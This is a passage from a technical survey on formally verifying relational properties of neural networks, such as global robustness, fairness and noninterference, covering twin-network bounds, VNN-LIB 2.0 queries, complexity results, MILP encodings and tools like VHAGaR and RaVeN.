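In the last row of the table, the proof took about 400 times as long as the search that found a counterexample at 0.99, which shows how quickly verification time can rise even on a very small network. The row also shows a weakness of the definition, because the guarantee covers fewer predictions as the threshold rises, and a network that never reaches the threshold satisfies the property trivially. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable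 anyway. Calibration methods, which bring a network's confidence into line with its accuracy, would address the problem separately.

### Precision lost between the copies

The product construction is exact, but the bounds that a verifier calculates on the product network can be very loose, even for a single neuron. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x), where x and x′ lie in [−1, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. The verifier must bound the difference between the outputs z = f(x) and z′ = f(x′).

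The true maximum is 0.1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and the inputs 0.6 and 0.5 give outputs that differ by exactly 0.1.

Interval propagation bounds each copy separately. Both outputs lie in [0, 1], so the calculated difference can be as large as 1. This bound would be the same without any constraint on the distance between x and x′.

A linear program can include that constraint. It describes each ReLU by the triangle relaxation, which for inputs between −1 and 1 is

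z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ (x + 1)/2

and likewise for z′ and x′. To make z − z′ as large as possible, the program puts z on the upper line and z′ as low as it can. Since x′ is at least x − 0.1, the lowest possible z′ is max(0, x − 0.1), and the difference is

(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.1)

Up to x = 0.1, the second term is zero and the difference grows with slope 1/2. Beyond that point, the difference falls with slope −1/2. Its maximum is therefore 1.1/2 = 0.55, at x = 0.1. By symmetry, z′ − z has the same bound.

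At this maximum, x is 0.1 and x′ is 0, so the inputs satisfy the constraint. The dependence between the two copies is lost at the ReLU. The true value of z is 0.1, but the triangle in the first copy allows 0.55, while z′ = 0 lies on the lower edge of the second copy's triangle. Each triangle is a valid approximation of its own run, but no constraint forces the two approximation errors to be in the same direction.

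Making the inputs closer hardly helps. With a tolerance of ε, the same calculation gives (1 + ε)/2, which is still 0.5 when the two copies receive identical inputs (ε = 0). Athavale, Teuber and colleagues describe the same effect for two copies of a neuron with this range, using a different relaxation, zonotopes. In their example, subtracting the results for the two copies gives a difference of up to 1 even though the inputs are equal.

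A complete verifier can recover the true value by splitting both ReLUs at zero, which produces four cases:

- If both inputs are at least zero, the outputs differ by |x − x′|, which is at most 0.1.
- If x is positive and x′ is not, then z′ = 0 and z = x ≤ x′ + 0.1 ≤ 0.1. The case with the roles reversed is the same.
- If neither input is positive, both outputs are zero.

Wang and colleagues instead constrain z − z′ directly by adding dependencies between the two copies. In this example, the single constraint |z − z′| ≤ |x − x′| gives a bound of 0.1 without splitting.

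### Stating the query in VNN-LIB

A VNN-LIB query describes the conditions on inputs and outputs, and a separate ONNX file contains the network. In early 2025, VNN-LIB could not express hyperproperties because version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output. The usual workaround was to merge the copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the verified file is not the one the user deploys.

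The current version can state such properties. As Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced on 14 December 2025, a query may now refer to several networks. With income and debts scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a query for the lender's promise looks like this, after an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network run1
  (declare-input X float32 [1,3])
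  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network run2
  (equal-to run1)
  (declare-input V float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output W float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (== X[0,0] V[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] V[0,1]))
(assert (== X[0,2] 0.0))
(assert (== V[0,2] 1.0))
(assert (!= Y[0,0] W[0,0]))
```

X and V are the inputs of the two runs, and Y and W are their scores. The equal-to line means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file. The assertions describe a violation, in which two applicants have the same income and debts but opposite flags and different scores. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the assertions, it has found such a pair. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the promise. For global robustness, inequalities between X and V replace the equalities. The confidence-based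 property can also be written this way if the ONNX file includes the softmax layer and the solver can bound softmax.

Solvers do not have to support the whole language. The standard defines subsets of it and a command that verifiers use to report what they support. At the time of the announcement, developers still had to upgrade their solvers, and Daggitt planned to send a team of students to help them. The field's annual competition uses VNN-LIB for its specifications (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), which gives developers a reason to keep up with the format.

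Roy and colleagues expect the equal-to line to make solvers much more efficient, because a solver can reuse a bound it derives for one copy on the other. Reusing bounds saves computation but does not by itself make the comparison more precise. In the one-neuron example, both copies already have the same bounds, and the linear program still gives 0.55. To reach 0.1 without splitting, a solver has to bound the difference between corresponding neurons, and the equal-to line at least identifies which neurons correspond.

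## Why comparing runs costs more than checking one

Verifiers prove local robustness for far larger networks than they do global robustness, even though complexity theory puts many relational properties in the same class as single-run properties. The gap can arise because a complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A product network of two copies is only twice as large as the original, but doubling the size can square the running time.

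### Properties that hold "for all" inputs

A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Verifying a single run of a ReLU network is in co-NP. Here a "no" answer means that some input violates the property, and the certificate lists which ReLUs are active and which output constraint fails. Fixing which ReLUs are active makes the network linear, so a linear program can check whether a matching input exists.

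Wurm shows that the same argument covers several runs. For two copies of a fixed network, the certificate lists the active ReLUs in both, and the linear program has twice as many variables. Checking the certificate still takes polynomial time, as it does for k copies. More generally, a property is in co-NP if it can be written as one block of "for all" quantifiers over inputs, followed by linear conditions on the networks' values. The neuron values need quantifiers too, but the inputs determine these values, so their quantifiers can go in the same block. A 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag then places the property in co-NP.

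The argument holds only if the weights are constants. If they can also vary, for instance because of memory faults, the formula contains products of unknowns. Wurm proves that finding a harmful combination of weights and inputs is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This is true even for networks without ReLUs, which can ordinarily be verified in polynomial time. Adding a second run never increases the difficulty this much.

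Single-run verification is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it is in co-NP and every other problem in co-NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Wurm proves the same for noninterference and monotonicity, though the monotonicity result was already known from work on rules extracted from networks. Unless P = NP, no complete verifier for any of these properties runs in polynomial time on every network.

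### A network that is constant exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable

Wurm's hardness proofs turn a logical formula into a network. The formula has m clauses, all of which must be true, and each clause is an "or" of three literals (variables or their negations). Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies such a formula is a classic NP-complete problem.

The network has one input z for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. It repeatedly uses the function clamp(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), which limits t to the range from 0 to 1.

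1. The literal "a" gets the value clamp(2z − 1), and "not a" gets clamp(1 − 2z). At z = 1 these are 1 and 0, and at z = 0 they are 0 and 1. At z = ½ both are 0.
2. Each clause gets the clamped sum of its literals.
3. M is the sum of all clause values. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, M is at most the number satisfied after rounding each z to 0 or 1.
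4. The output is g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. If the formula is satisfiable, g is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 where all inputs are ½.

The construction works the same way for shorter clauses, such as the four clauses "a or b", "not a or b", "a or not b" and "not a or not b". Every assignment satisfies exactly three of them, so M is at most 3 and g = ReLU(M − 3) is always 0. If the last clause is removed, a = b = 1 satisfies the whole formula, and the output becomes ReLU(M − 2), which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (½, ½).

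If all inputs are secret, noninterference means that the output is constant. A complete noninterference checker could therefore decide whether a given formula is satisfiable. For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and requires that ReLU(g − t) never fall as t rises. If g is always 0, the output is too. If g is 1 at some point, raising t from 0 to 1 at that point lowers the output from 1 to 0. The network g also shows that global robustness is hard to check. With inputs between 0 and 1, ε = 1 and δ = ½, every pair of inputs is within ε, and g is robust exactly when it is constant.

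Researchers also use a similar encoding to test verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks. The right answers are known in advance, so a wrong verdict reveals a bug in the verifier.

Completeness concerns only the worst case, so trained networks need not resemble these constructions. Analysing one run and comparing two can also differ in difficulty for some types of network, even when the general problems belong to the same complexity class. For a single ReLU layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each output over a box almost instantly. But *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether such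 a layer always gives different outputs for different inputs. This holds even if each neuron has at most two non-zero weights. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long satisfiability takes to decide, the worst-case time must be exponential in the number of neurons and inputs.

### Mixing "for all" with "there exists"

Some security properties need both kinds of quantifier. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally until a small patch, the trigger, appears in the image, and then always outputs the attacker's chosen class j. The network has such a trigger if

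∃ τ ∀ x : class(N(x with patch τ)) = j

The natural certificate for trigger detection is the trigger τ, but checking it means proving a property of every image, which is co-NP-complete. Problems of this form, "there exists" followed by "for all", make up the class Σ₂P, one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm proves that trigger detection is Σ₂P-complete when each patch pixel takes one of finitely many values.

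The proof reuses M, with some of the formula's variables as patch pixels and the rest as ordinary inputs. The network has two outputs, M and the constant m − ½, which is the target class's output. The target class wins on every image exactly when the patch makes the formula false for all values of the remaining variables. Deciding whether such a patch exists is known to be Σ₂P-complete.

A scanner could run one verification query for each possible trigger, but even a 3 × 3 pixel patch with 256 grey levels allows about 5 × 10²¹ triggers. Wurm's result implies that no method can always succeed with polynomially many queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few computer scientists expect. Practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse therefore use heuristics to search for likely triggers.

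If patch pixels can take any real value, the problem is still in Σ₂P, but whether it is Σ₂P-complete is an open question. The proof no longer works because a patch pixel of ½ makes a literal and its negation both false, which no truth assignment can do.

In two of Wurm's other problems, "for all" comes first. Output indistinguishability compares two groups of inputs, A₁ and A₂, such as loan applicants without and with the illness flag:

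∀ x ∈ A₁ ∃ x′ ∈ A₂ : |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ

and the same with the groups exchanged. Every score that is possible in one group must be close to a score that is possible in the other. The quantifier that prevents the co-NP argument is the inner "there exists x′". A single pair of applicants with different scores refutes nothing, because another x′ might match. A refutation needs an x together with a proof that no x′ comes close.

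The tolerance δ is not what makes the difference. Wurm introduces output indistinguishability as the metric version of noninterference and concludes that the property practitioners want lies one level above the exact one. But noninterference with a tolerance can also be written with "for all" alone:

∀ x, x′ : public(x) = public(x′) ⟹ |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ

A single pair of inputs that differ only in the flag can refute this property, so checking it stays in co-NP. The property also gives an individual applicant a stronger guarantee than output indistinguishability does. Suppose the only public input is an income between 0 and 1, and the score equals the income without the flag and 1 minus the income with it. Both groups can receive every score from 0 to 1, so output indistinguishability holds even with δ = 0. Yet an applicant with an income of 0.9 scores 0.9 without the flag and 0.1 with it.

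Universal vulnerability means that a classifier is robust nowhere:

∀ x ∃ τ : ‖τ‖ ≤ ε and class(N(x + τ)) ≠ class(N(x))

The inner quantifier, here "there exists τ", again prevents the co-NP argument, because refuting the property requires finding an input and proving that the network is locally robust there. The order of the quantifiers matters, because a guarantee that no single perturbation fools all of k given images is a "for all τ" statement about k copies of the network and therefore stays in co-NP.

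Wurm places both problems in Π₂P, the counterpart of Σ₂P in which "for all" comes first. Wurm conjectures that output indistinguishability is complete for Π₂P, but no one has proved completeness for either problem, so both may be easier than the hardest problems in the class.

### What a second copy adds to the search

Doubling the length of a certificate adds little work for someone checking it, but it can greatly enlarge the verifier's search for one. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and k copies together have up to 2ᵏⁿ. With 20 unstable ReLUs per copy, one copy has up to about a million patterns and two have up to about a trillion. At 10,000 patterns a second, searching them all takes under two minutes for one copy and about three and a half years for two. In practice, good bounds rule out most patterns. Two nearby inputs also usually put most ReLUs in the same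 state, but a verifier can't use this if it treats the copies as unrelated.

Some verifiers split the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting ReLUs, which works well when there are few inputs. A product network has twice as many inputs as the original. If a network has five inputs and the verifier cuts the range of each into four parts, checking one run requires 1,024 boxes, while comparing two runs requires about a million pairs. If ε is smaller than the width of a part, only pairs of identical or touching boxes matter, but there are still 100,000 of these. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues warn against the shortcut of always giving both copies the same box, because it would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a cut, such as 0.48 and 0.52 when the cut is at 0.5.

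Global properties also cover wide regions, which make more ReLUs unstable. The unstable neuron x₁ − x₂ in the small example network becomes stable if each input stays within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.3), because its value then lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Fukuda and colleagues measured a related effect on two copies of a network, with 2,068 ReLUs in total. On average, 17 ReLUs were unstable when an eighth of the input dimensions could vary, and 406 were unstable when all of them could, even though the regions were small boxes around given images.

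Wide regions also make single-run properties harder to verify. One competition benchmark requires safety guarantees over a controller's whole state space, and its networks have only two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Comparing runs is also harder because the approximation errors of two separately relaxed copies can add instead of cancelling. In the one-neuron example, the bound on the difference was ½ even for identical inputs. If a network's output adds up 100 such neurons, the bound can be off by 50. A single-run proof can still succeed despite such errors if the output is far from its limit, but a relational proof has to fit them within δ, which is usually small.

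Lost dependencies can worsen bounds much more in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds in digit classifiers with interval bounds, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Memory can also run out. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that in branch and bound with α,β-CROWN, the adjustable slopes for each neuron take up more memory than the weights. Two copies of the network can share weights, but each needs its own slopes for the verifier to bound it as tightly as possible.

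### The gap in network size

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports linear bounds for single runs of VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any competing tool completed in the paper's tests had about 968,000 neurons. However, computed bounds may be too loose to prove a property.

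The annual competition gives a better idea of what verifiers can prove. In 2025, it included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allowed 100 seconds for each robustness question. Vorobyov and Ilyushin later completed a proof for the largest of these classifiers. The table compares these results with those for the largest networks in recent work on global robustness.

| Work | What was bounded or proved | Network | Result |
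|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2026 | Bounds on one run | 13.6 million neurons | Bounds computed |
| Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026 | Robustness near one image | About 3.8 million parameters | One property proved |
| Fukuda and colleagues, 2026 | Global robustness in a small region around an image | 9,518 neurons | 50 of 156 problems solved |
| Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026 | Global robustness of confident predictions, all inputs | 500 ReLUs, 561 inputs | Proved for small perturbations |
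| Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024 | Global robustness of confident predictions | At most 15 ReLUs | Proved for most networks tested |

The largest single-run network in the table has about 1,400 times as many neurons as the largest relational one. That ratio overstates the difference in what verifiers can prove, because the single-run result consists only of bounds. The properties and regions also differ, and parameter counts can't be compared directly with neuron counts.

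Researchers have used the collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs for both kinds of property, so these networks allow a closer comparison. The 2025 competition set a limit of 116 seconds for each single-run property. TwoSafe, the tool of Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, took between 146 and 6,914 seconds to prove global robustness for one of these networks, depending on the confidence threshold and the version of the property. The proofs covered only part of the input domain.

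Network size alone doesn't reliably predict how long verification takes. TwoSafe completed some proofs for the network with 500 ReLUs in less than three seconds. That network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, while the collision-avoidance network has six hidden layers.

Part of the gap also exists because there has been little work on relational properties. Fukuda and colleagues call relational verification "much underexplored", and Athavale, Teuber and colleagues found no standard benchmark set for global robustness. The competition has driven progress on single-run tools since 2020, but few of its benchmarks compare runs. One of those few requires networks for database systems and video streaming to give a larger output for the larger of two inputs.

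## Exact verification with twin networks and integer programming

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can describe both copies of a twin network exactly. A solver can then find the largest possible difference between the two outputs, which is the smallest δ for which the network is globally robust. On its own, this method works for networks with a few dozen ReLUs. Larger networks need approximations or extra constraints between the copies, and some researchers have switched to networks made of logic gates.

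### The complete program

For output j of a ReLU network N, an input region Ω and an input tolerance ε, the program is

maximise Nⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x′)

subject to three groups of constraints:

1. Both x and x′ lie in Ω, and −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate i.
2. In every layer, a = Wz + b and a′ = Wz′ + b, where z and z′ are the outputs of the previous layer. For the first layer, these are x and x′.
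3. For every ReLU whose input lies between L < 0 and U > 0, z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ U·d and z ≤ a − L·(1 − d), where d is 0 or 1. The second copy has the same constraints on z′ and a′, with its own binary variable d′.

The objective needs no absolute value because if a pair (x, x′) satisfies the constraints, so does (x′, x), and swapping the inputs only reverses the sign of the difference. To check a given δ, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a pair whose outputs differ by more than δ or proves that no such pair exists.

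A small network from Wang, Huang and Zhu's 2022 paper shows the program at work. It computes

a₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂, a₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂, a₃ = ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂), output = ReLU(a₃)

for inputs between −1 and 1. All three ReLUs are unstable, so the program has six binary variables. For ε = 0.1, the maximum is 0.2. The inputs (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) reach it, with outputs of 0.65 and 0.45.

The solver's worst-case time is exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes for the single-run version of this encoding. Loose values of L and U also slow the solver, because they weaken the bounds it computes by letting d take fractional values.

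Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, solved an early program of this type with the question reversed, looking for the smallest perturbation that makes some confident prediction of a class tie with or fall behind at least two other classes. A prediction counts as confident if its softmax probability is at least α times that of every other class. This is equivalent to a lead of at least ln α in the scores, which is a linear condition, so softmax does not have to be approximated. Solving took at most 1.5 seconds for networks with 15 hidden neurons. For 70 hidden neurons, it took between 86 and 2,247 seconds on 360 parallel processes, and they sometimes had to set α high, which excludes many inputs from the guarantee.

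### Linear bounds on the difference between two ReLUs

The program above connects the copies only at the inputs and in the objective. The interleaving twin-network encoding of Wang and colleagues also connects them at every neuron, through the difference variables Δa = a − a′ and Δz = z − z′. Because the copies have the same weights and biases, the biases cancel and each layer's Δa equals W times the previous layer's Δz.

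In the exact program, these variables add no information. They become useful when the solver replaces a ReLU with linear constraints, because it can then bound Δz directly. The derivation starts from two facts. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, and it never increases the distance between them. If Δa ≥ 0, it follows that 0 ≤ Δz ≤ Δa. If Δa ≤ 0, it follows that Δa ≤ Δz ≤ 0. Both cases fit into one formula:

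min(0, Δa) ≤ Δz ≤ max(0, Δa)

On a graph of Δz against Δa, this region consists of two triangles that touch at the origin. It is not convex, so a linear program cannot describe it exactly. Suppose that Δa lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The upper boundary, max(0, Δa), has the value 0 at l and the value u at u. It bends downwards between these points, so the straight line that joins them never lies below it. In the same way, the line that joins the ends of min(0, Δa) never lies above that boundary. The two lines are the bounds:

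l(u − Δa)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δa − l)/(u − l)

If the range of Δa is all we know about the neuron, no other pair of lines is tighter. Fukuda and colleagues still build on these bounds in 2026, but write Δx for Δa and Δy for Δz.

In the earlier example of a single ReLU, the two inputs differ by at most 0.1, so l = −0.1 and u = 0.1. The upper bound becomes (Δa + 0.1)/2, which is at most 0.1, the true maximum. A linear program with a separate triangle for each copy gave 0.55. The new bounds are still not exact, since they allow the outputs to differ by 0.05 when the inputs are equal. But this error shrinks with ε, while the error of the separate triangles depends mainly on how far each input can range.

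The slack accumulates over several layers, as the three-ReLU network shows:

1. For ε = 0.1, Δa₁ and Δa₂ both lie between −0.15 and 0.15. The bounds give Δz₁ ≤ (Δa₁ + 0.15)/2 and Δz₂ ≥ (Δa₂ − 0.15)/2.
2. Subtracting gives Δa₃ ≤ (Δa₁ − Δa₂)/2 + 0.15. In terms of the inputs, Δa₁ − Δa₂ equals 1.5(x₁ − x₁′) − 0.5(x₂ − x₂′), which is at most 0.2. So Δa₃ is at most 0.25.
3. For the last ReLU, Wang and colleagues use the simpler range from −0.3 to 0.3 for Δa₃. The output difference is then at most (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275.

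The exact answer is 0.2, so the bound is 38% too high.

### Trading exactness for speed

Adding difference variables keeps the program exact, but Wang and colleagues combine them with two steps that do not.

One step is to divide the network into blocks of a few layers and solve each block separately. A block passes on only the range of each neuron and the range of each difference, so the next block may combine values that cannot occur together. If the example network is divided after its first layer, the bound on the output difference is 0.3. A difference of 0.3 would require Δz₁ = 0.15 and Δz₂ = −0.15 at the same time, but x₂ must be 0.1 larger than x₂′ for the first and 0.1 smaller for the second. Without difference variables, the same division gives a bound of 1.5.

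The other step replaces most ReLUs with linear constraints, keeping the binary variables only for neurons whose linear bounds are loosest. Both steps can only increase the calculated difference, so the result remains a sound upper bound. Keeping more binary variables makes the bound tighter but takes longer.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with Reluplex and the exact program on networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars, for ε = 0.001:

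| Hidden ReLUs | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Approximate method | Exact bound | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | Over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | Over 24 h | Over 24 h | 50 s | Unknown | 0.0731 |

The largest network tested was a digit classifier with 5,824 ReLUs, and verifying it took 3.5 hours on a four-core machine. When every pixel could change by up to 2/255, the upper bound on the change in one output was 1.521. An attack on the images in the dataset found a change of 0.519, so the true maximum lies between these values.

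Even a loose bound can be enough in an application. In a simulated cruise-control system, a five-layer network estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image. An analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. Wang and colleagues certified that pixel changes of up to 2/255 move the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's largest error on unperturbed images was 0.0730, so the total error is at most 0.1298 and the car stays safe. However, 0.0730 is only the largest error in a dataset, and the proof would no longer apply if an image unlike those in the dataset produced a larger one.

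Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, kept the linear difference bounds but replaced the MILP solver with bound propagation on a graphics processor. Their tool, GROCET, also splits cases by the sign of Δa, so in each case only one of the two triangles remains. For a network with 1,416 ReLUs, it took 0.3 hours instead of 4.8 and lowered one bound from 0.578 to 0.446. But for an image classifier with 10,816 ReLUs, GROCET ran for 28 hours and returned a bound of 848, although an attack found a change of only 1.1. Training the network to keep the bound small reduced it to 56 but lowered test accuracy from 76% to 69%.

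### VHAGaR and the smallest safe margin

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) calculates how confident a classifier's prediction must be to withstand a given perturbation. This is useful because a limit on how far the scores can move does not directly show whether the predicted class can change. Confidence here means the margin, which is the score of the predicted class c minus the highest score of any other class. The paper's tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest κ such that every input with a margin of at least κ keeps its class under every permitted perturbation.

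MILP solvers cannot handle a condition on "all inputs" in a continuous region, so VHAGaR looks for the most confident prediction that the perturbation can overturn. For each possible wrong class t, it solves

maximise κ

subject to

- N_c(x) − Nᵢ(x) ≥ κ for every class i other than c
- N_t(x′) − Nᵢ(x′) > 0 for every class i other than t
- x′ is a permitted perturbed version of x
- the layer and ReLU constraints hold for both copies.

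The largest κ over all wrong classes is the threshold, and every prediction with a higher margin is safe.

While it runs, the solver maintains a lower and an upper bound on the threshold. The lower bound is the margin of the most confident prediction it has overturned so far, and the upper bound is a proved limit on how high such a margin can be. The threshold still lies between the bounds if time runs out, and if they meet, the answer is exact up to the precision of the solver.

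#### Constraints between the copies

VHAGaR reduces the search by working out in advance which of two corresponding neurons must have the larger value. In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's example, a network with four ReLUs in its first layer and two in its second classifies 4 × 4 images. The perturbation sets the top-left pixel to 0 (black).

1. The top-left pixel is at least as bright in x as in x′. All other pixels are equal.
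2. Three neurons in the first layer do not use the top-left pixel. Each has the same value in both copies, so d = d′ and one binary variable is enough for both.
3. The fourth neuron gives the pixel a positive weight, so z ≥ z′. If it is active for the blackened image, it is also active for the original, so d ≥ d′.
4. In the second layer, one neuron gives the fourth neuron a positive weight, so z ≥ z′ and d ≥ d′ again. The other gives it a negative weight, which reverses both inequalities.

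The six ReLUs have 12 binary variables across the two copies, which allow 4,096 combinations. The constraints leave 216, because the three shared variables have 8 combinations and each of the other three pairs can take only 3 of its 4 combinations.

If the weights do not determine the order of z and z′, VHAGaR compares the ranges of the two neurons or solves a smaller MILP to find the sign of z − z′. These constraints are all proved to hold, so they exclude no real pair of runs and the program stays exact.

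VHAGaR supports seven perturbations: independent changes to every pixel, brightness, contrast, a black square, arbitrary changes within a square patch, translation, and rotation by a fixed angle. Many of them determine in advance which of the two network copies has the larger value at some neurons. For instance, brightening an image adds the same number to every pixel, so the input of a first-layer neuron rises if its weights have a positive sum and falls if the sum is negative. Independent pixel changes don't determine this order, because each pixel may become lighter or darker.

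#### Results against Marabou

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou, which they extended with a binary search over κ. Each solver had three hours per problem. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the safe margin, as percentages of the largest margin the network gives to any input. A single percentage means the bounds met. The last column gives the largest margin of any image in the dataset. All figures are averages over several classes.

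| Network | Perturbation | VHAGaR | Marabou | Largest margin in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58%, 3.9 min | 30–157%, 180 min | 73% |
| Digits, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44%, 180 min | 3–181%, 180 min | 30% |
| Digits, 550 neurons | 9 × 9 black square | 36%, 1.2 min | 10–195%, 180 min | 30% |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25%, 4.9 min | 0–304%, 180 min | 42% |
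| Colour photographs, 664 neurons | 9 × 9 patch | 51–62%, 63 min | 1–313%, 180 min | 43% |

On average, VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds were 1.9 percentage points apart, compared with 154.7 for Marabou's, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. Marabou's average exaggerates the difference because it includes upper bounds above 100%, which are uninformative since no input has a margin that large. Lowering these bounds to 100% would narrow the gap considerably.

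Most of the speedup comes from the constraints between the copies. In tests on two networks that classify digits, the full tool was 78.6 times faster than the plain two-copy program, but only 1.7 times faster than a version with the constraints but without the attack that gives the solver a starting point. For a 3 × 3 black square on the 550-neuron network, both versions with the constraints finished in under a minute, while the plain program still had bounds of 4% and 24% after three hours.

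An exact threshold can still be too high to be useful in practice. For the 9 × 9 black square, predictions are safe above 36% of the maximum margin, but the most confident digits in the dataset reach only 30% on average, so the guarantee covers few real images, if any. For shifts of one to three pixels, the threshold rises to 93%. The thresholds are high partly because VHAGaR searches all possible images, including meaningless noise. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested only images from the dataset, the most confident predictions they could overturn had margins about nine times lower on average than those VHAGaR found.

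*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) treats VHAGaR as the state of the art in verified global robustness. The networks certified in that paper are of similar size or larger, including one with 1,664 hidden neurons, but they were trained specifically to be globally robust.

### Exact checks for networks of logic gates

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, verify networks that compute with bits instead of real numbers. Each neuron in a logic-gate network is a gate that computes a Boolean function of two bits, such as AND or XOR. The connections are random and stay fixed, while training chooses one of the 16 possible functions for each gate. The finished network is a Boolean circuit, so a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true, can search for a violating pair without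 approximation.

The formula contains two copies of the circuit and conditions on their inputs and outputs:

- Numerical features use a thermometer code. With five bits, the values 2 and 3 become 11000 and 11100. Two values are at most ε steps apart if, whenever bit k of one code is 1, bit k − ε of the other is 1 too.
- Each class has its own block of output bits, and its score is the number of 1s in the block. The formula sorts each block so that the 1s come first, which makes it possible to compare two scores bit by bit.
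- The confidence of a prediction is the winning class's share of all the 1s. The formula requires a confidence above κ for the first input and a different class for the second.

If the solver proves that no assignment satisfies the formula, the network is robust for all predictions with confidence above κ. Checking fairness requires changing only the conditions on the inputs.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on tabular data, including the four datasets that Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues had used with Marabou. They report that fairness checks at fixed confidence thresholds each took less than 10 seconds for two example networks, one of which has 300 gates per layer and predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. One fairness proof for a COMPAS network had taken 171 minutes with Marabou. However, the networks and machines were different, and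 Kresse and colleagues did not publish a direct comparison because they could not reproduce the earlier running times.

They also used binary search to find the lowest safe threshold for each network, with a limit of eight hours. When the property was fairness, the search succeeded for every dataset except German Credit, where it timed out on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. On the Adult income data, enlarging the output layer from 150 to 300 gates made verification much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect. A larger output layer also distinguishes more levels of confidence, and it raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4%.

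To rule out trivial guarantees, Kresse and colleagues checked whether any input reached each threshold they found. For fairness, at least one input always did. For robustness on the Adult data, no input reached the threshold when each numerical feature could change by four or five steps.

The guarantee applies to the coded inputs, in which each numerical feature is divided into at most 20 ranges (five for German Credit). Incomes in the same range become the same input and always receive the same answer. Two almost equal incomes on either side of a boundary differ by one step, so only a proof with ε of at least 1, generally the slowest setting, covers them.

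## How RaVeN bounds the difference between two runs

Even without an exact integer program, a verifier can propagate bounds on difference variables from layer to layer, as it does for the neurons of a single run. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced this technique for two similar networks that receive the same input. Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, bound the differences between runs of one network on different inputs. Their tool, RaVeN, then uses these bounds in a linear program.

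### ReluDiff: two networks, one input

Engineers often compress a trained network, for instance by rounding its weights, so that it can run on a small device. Paulsen and colleagues wanted to prove that the compressed network gives nearly the same output as the original for every input in a region. The two networks have the same structure, so every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Let the compressed network have weights W and neuron values z, and let the original have W′ and z′. If there are no biases, the weighted sums in the next layer differ by

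Δa = WΔz + (W − W′)z′

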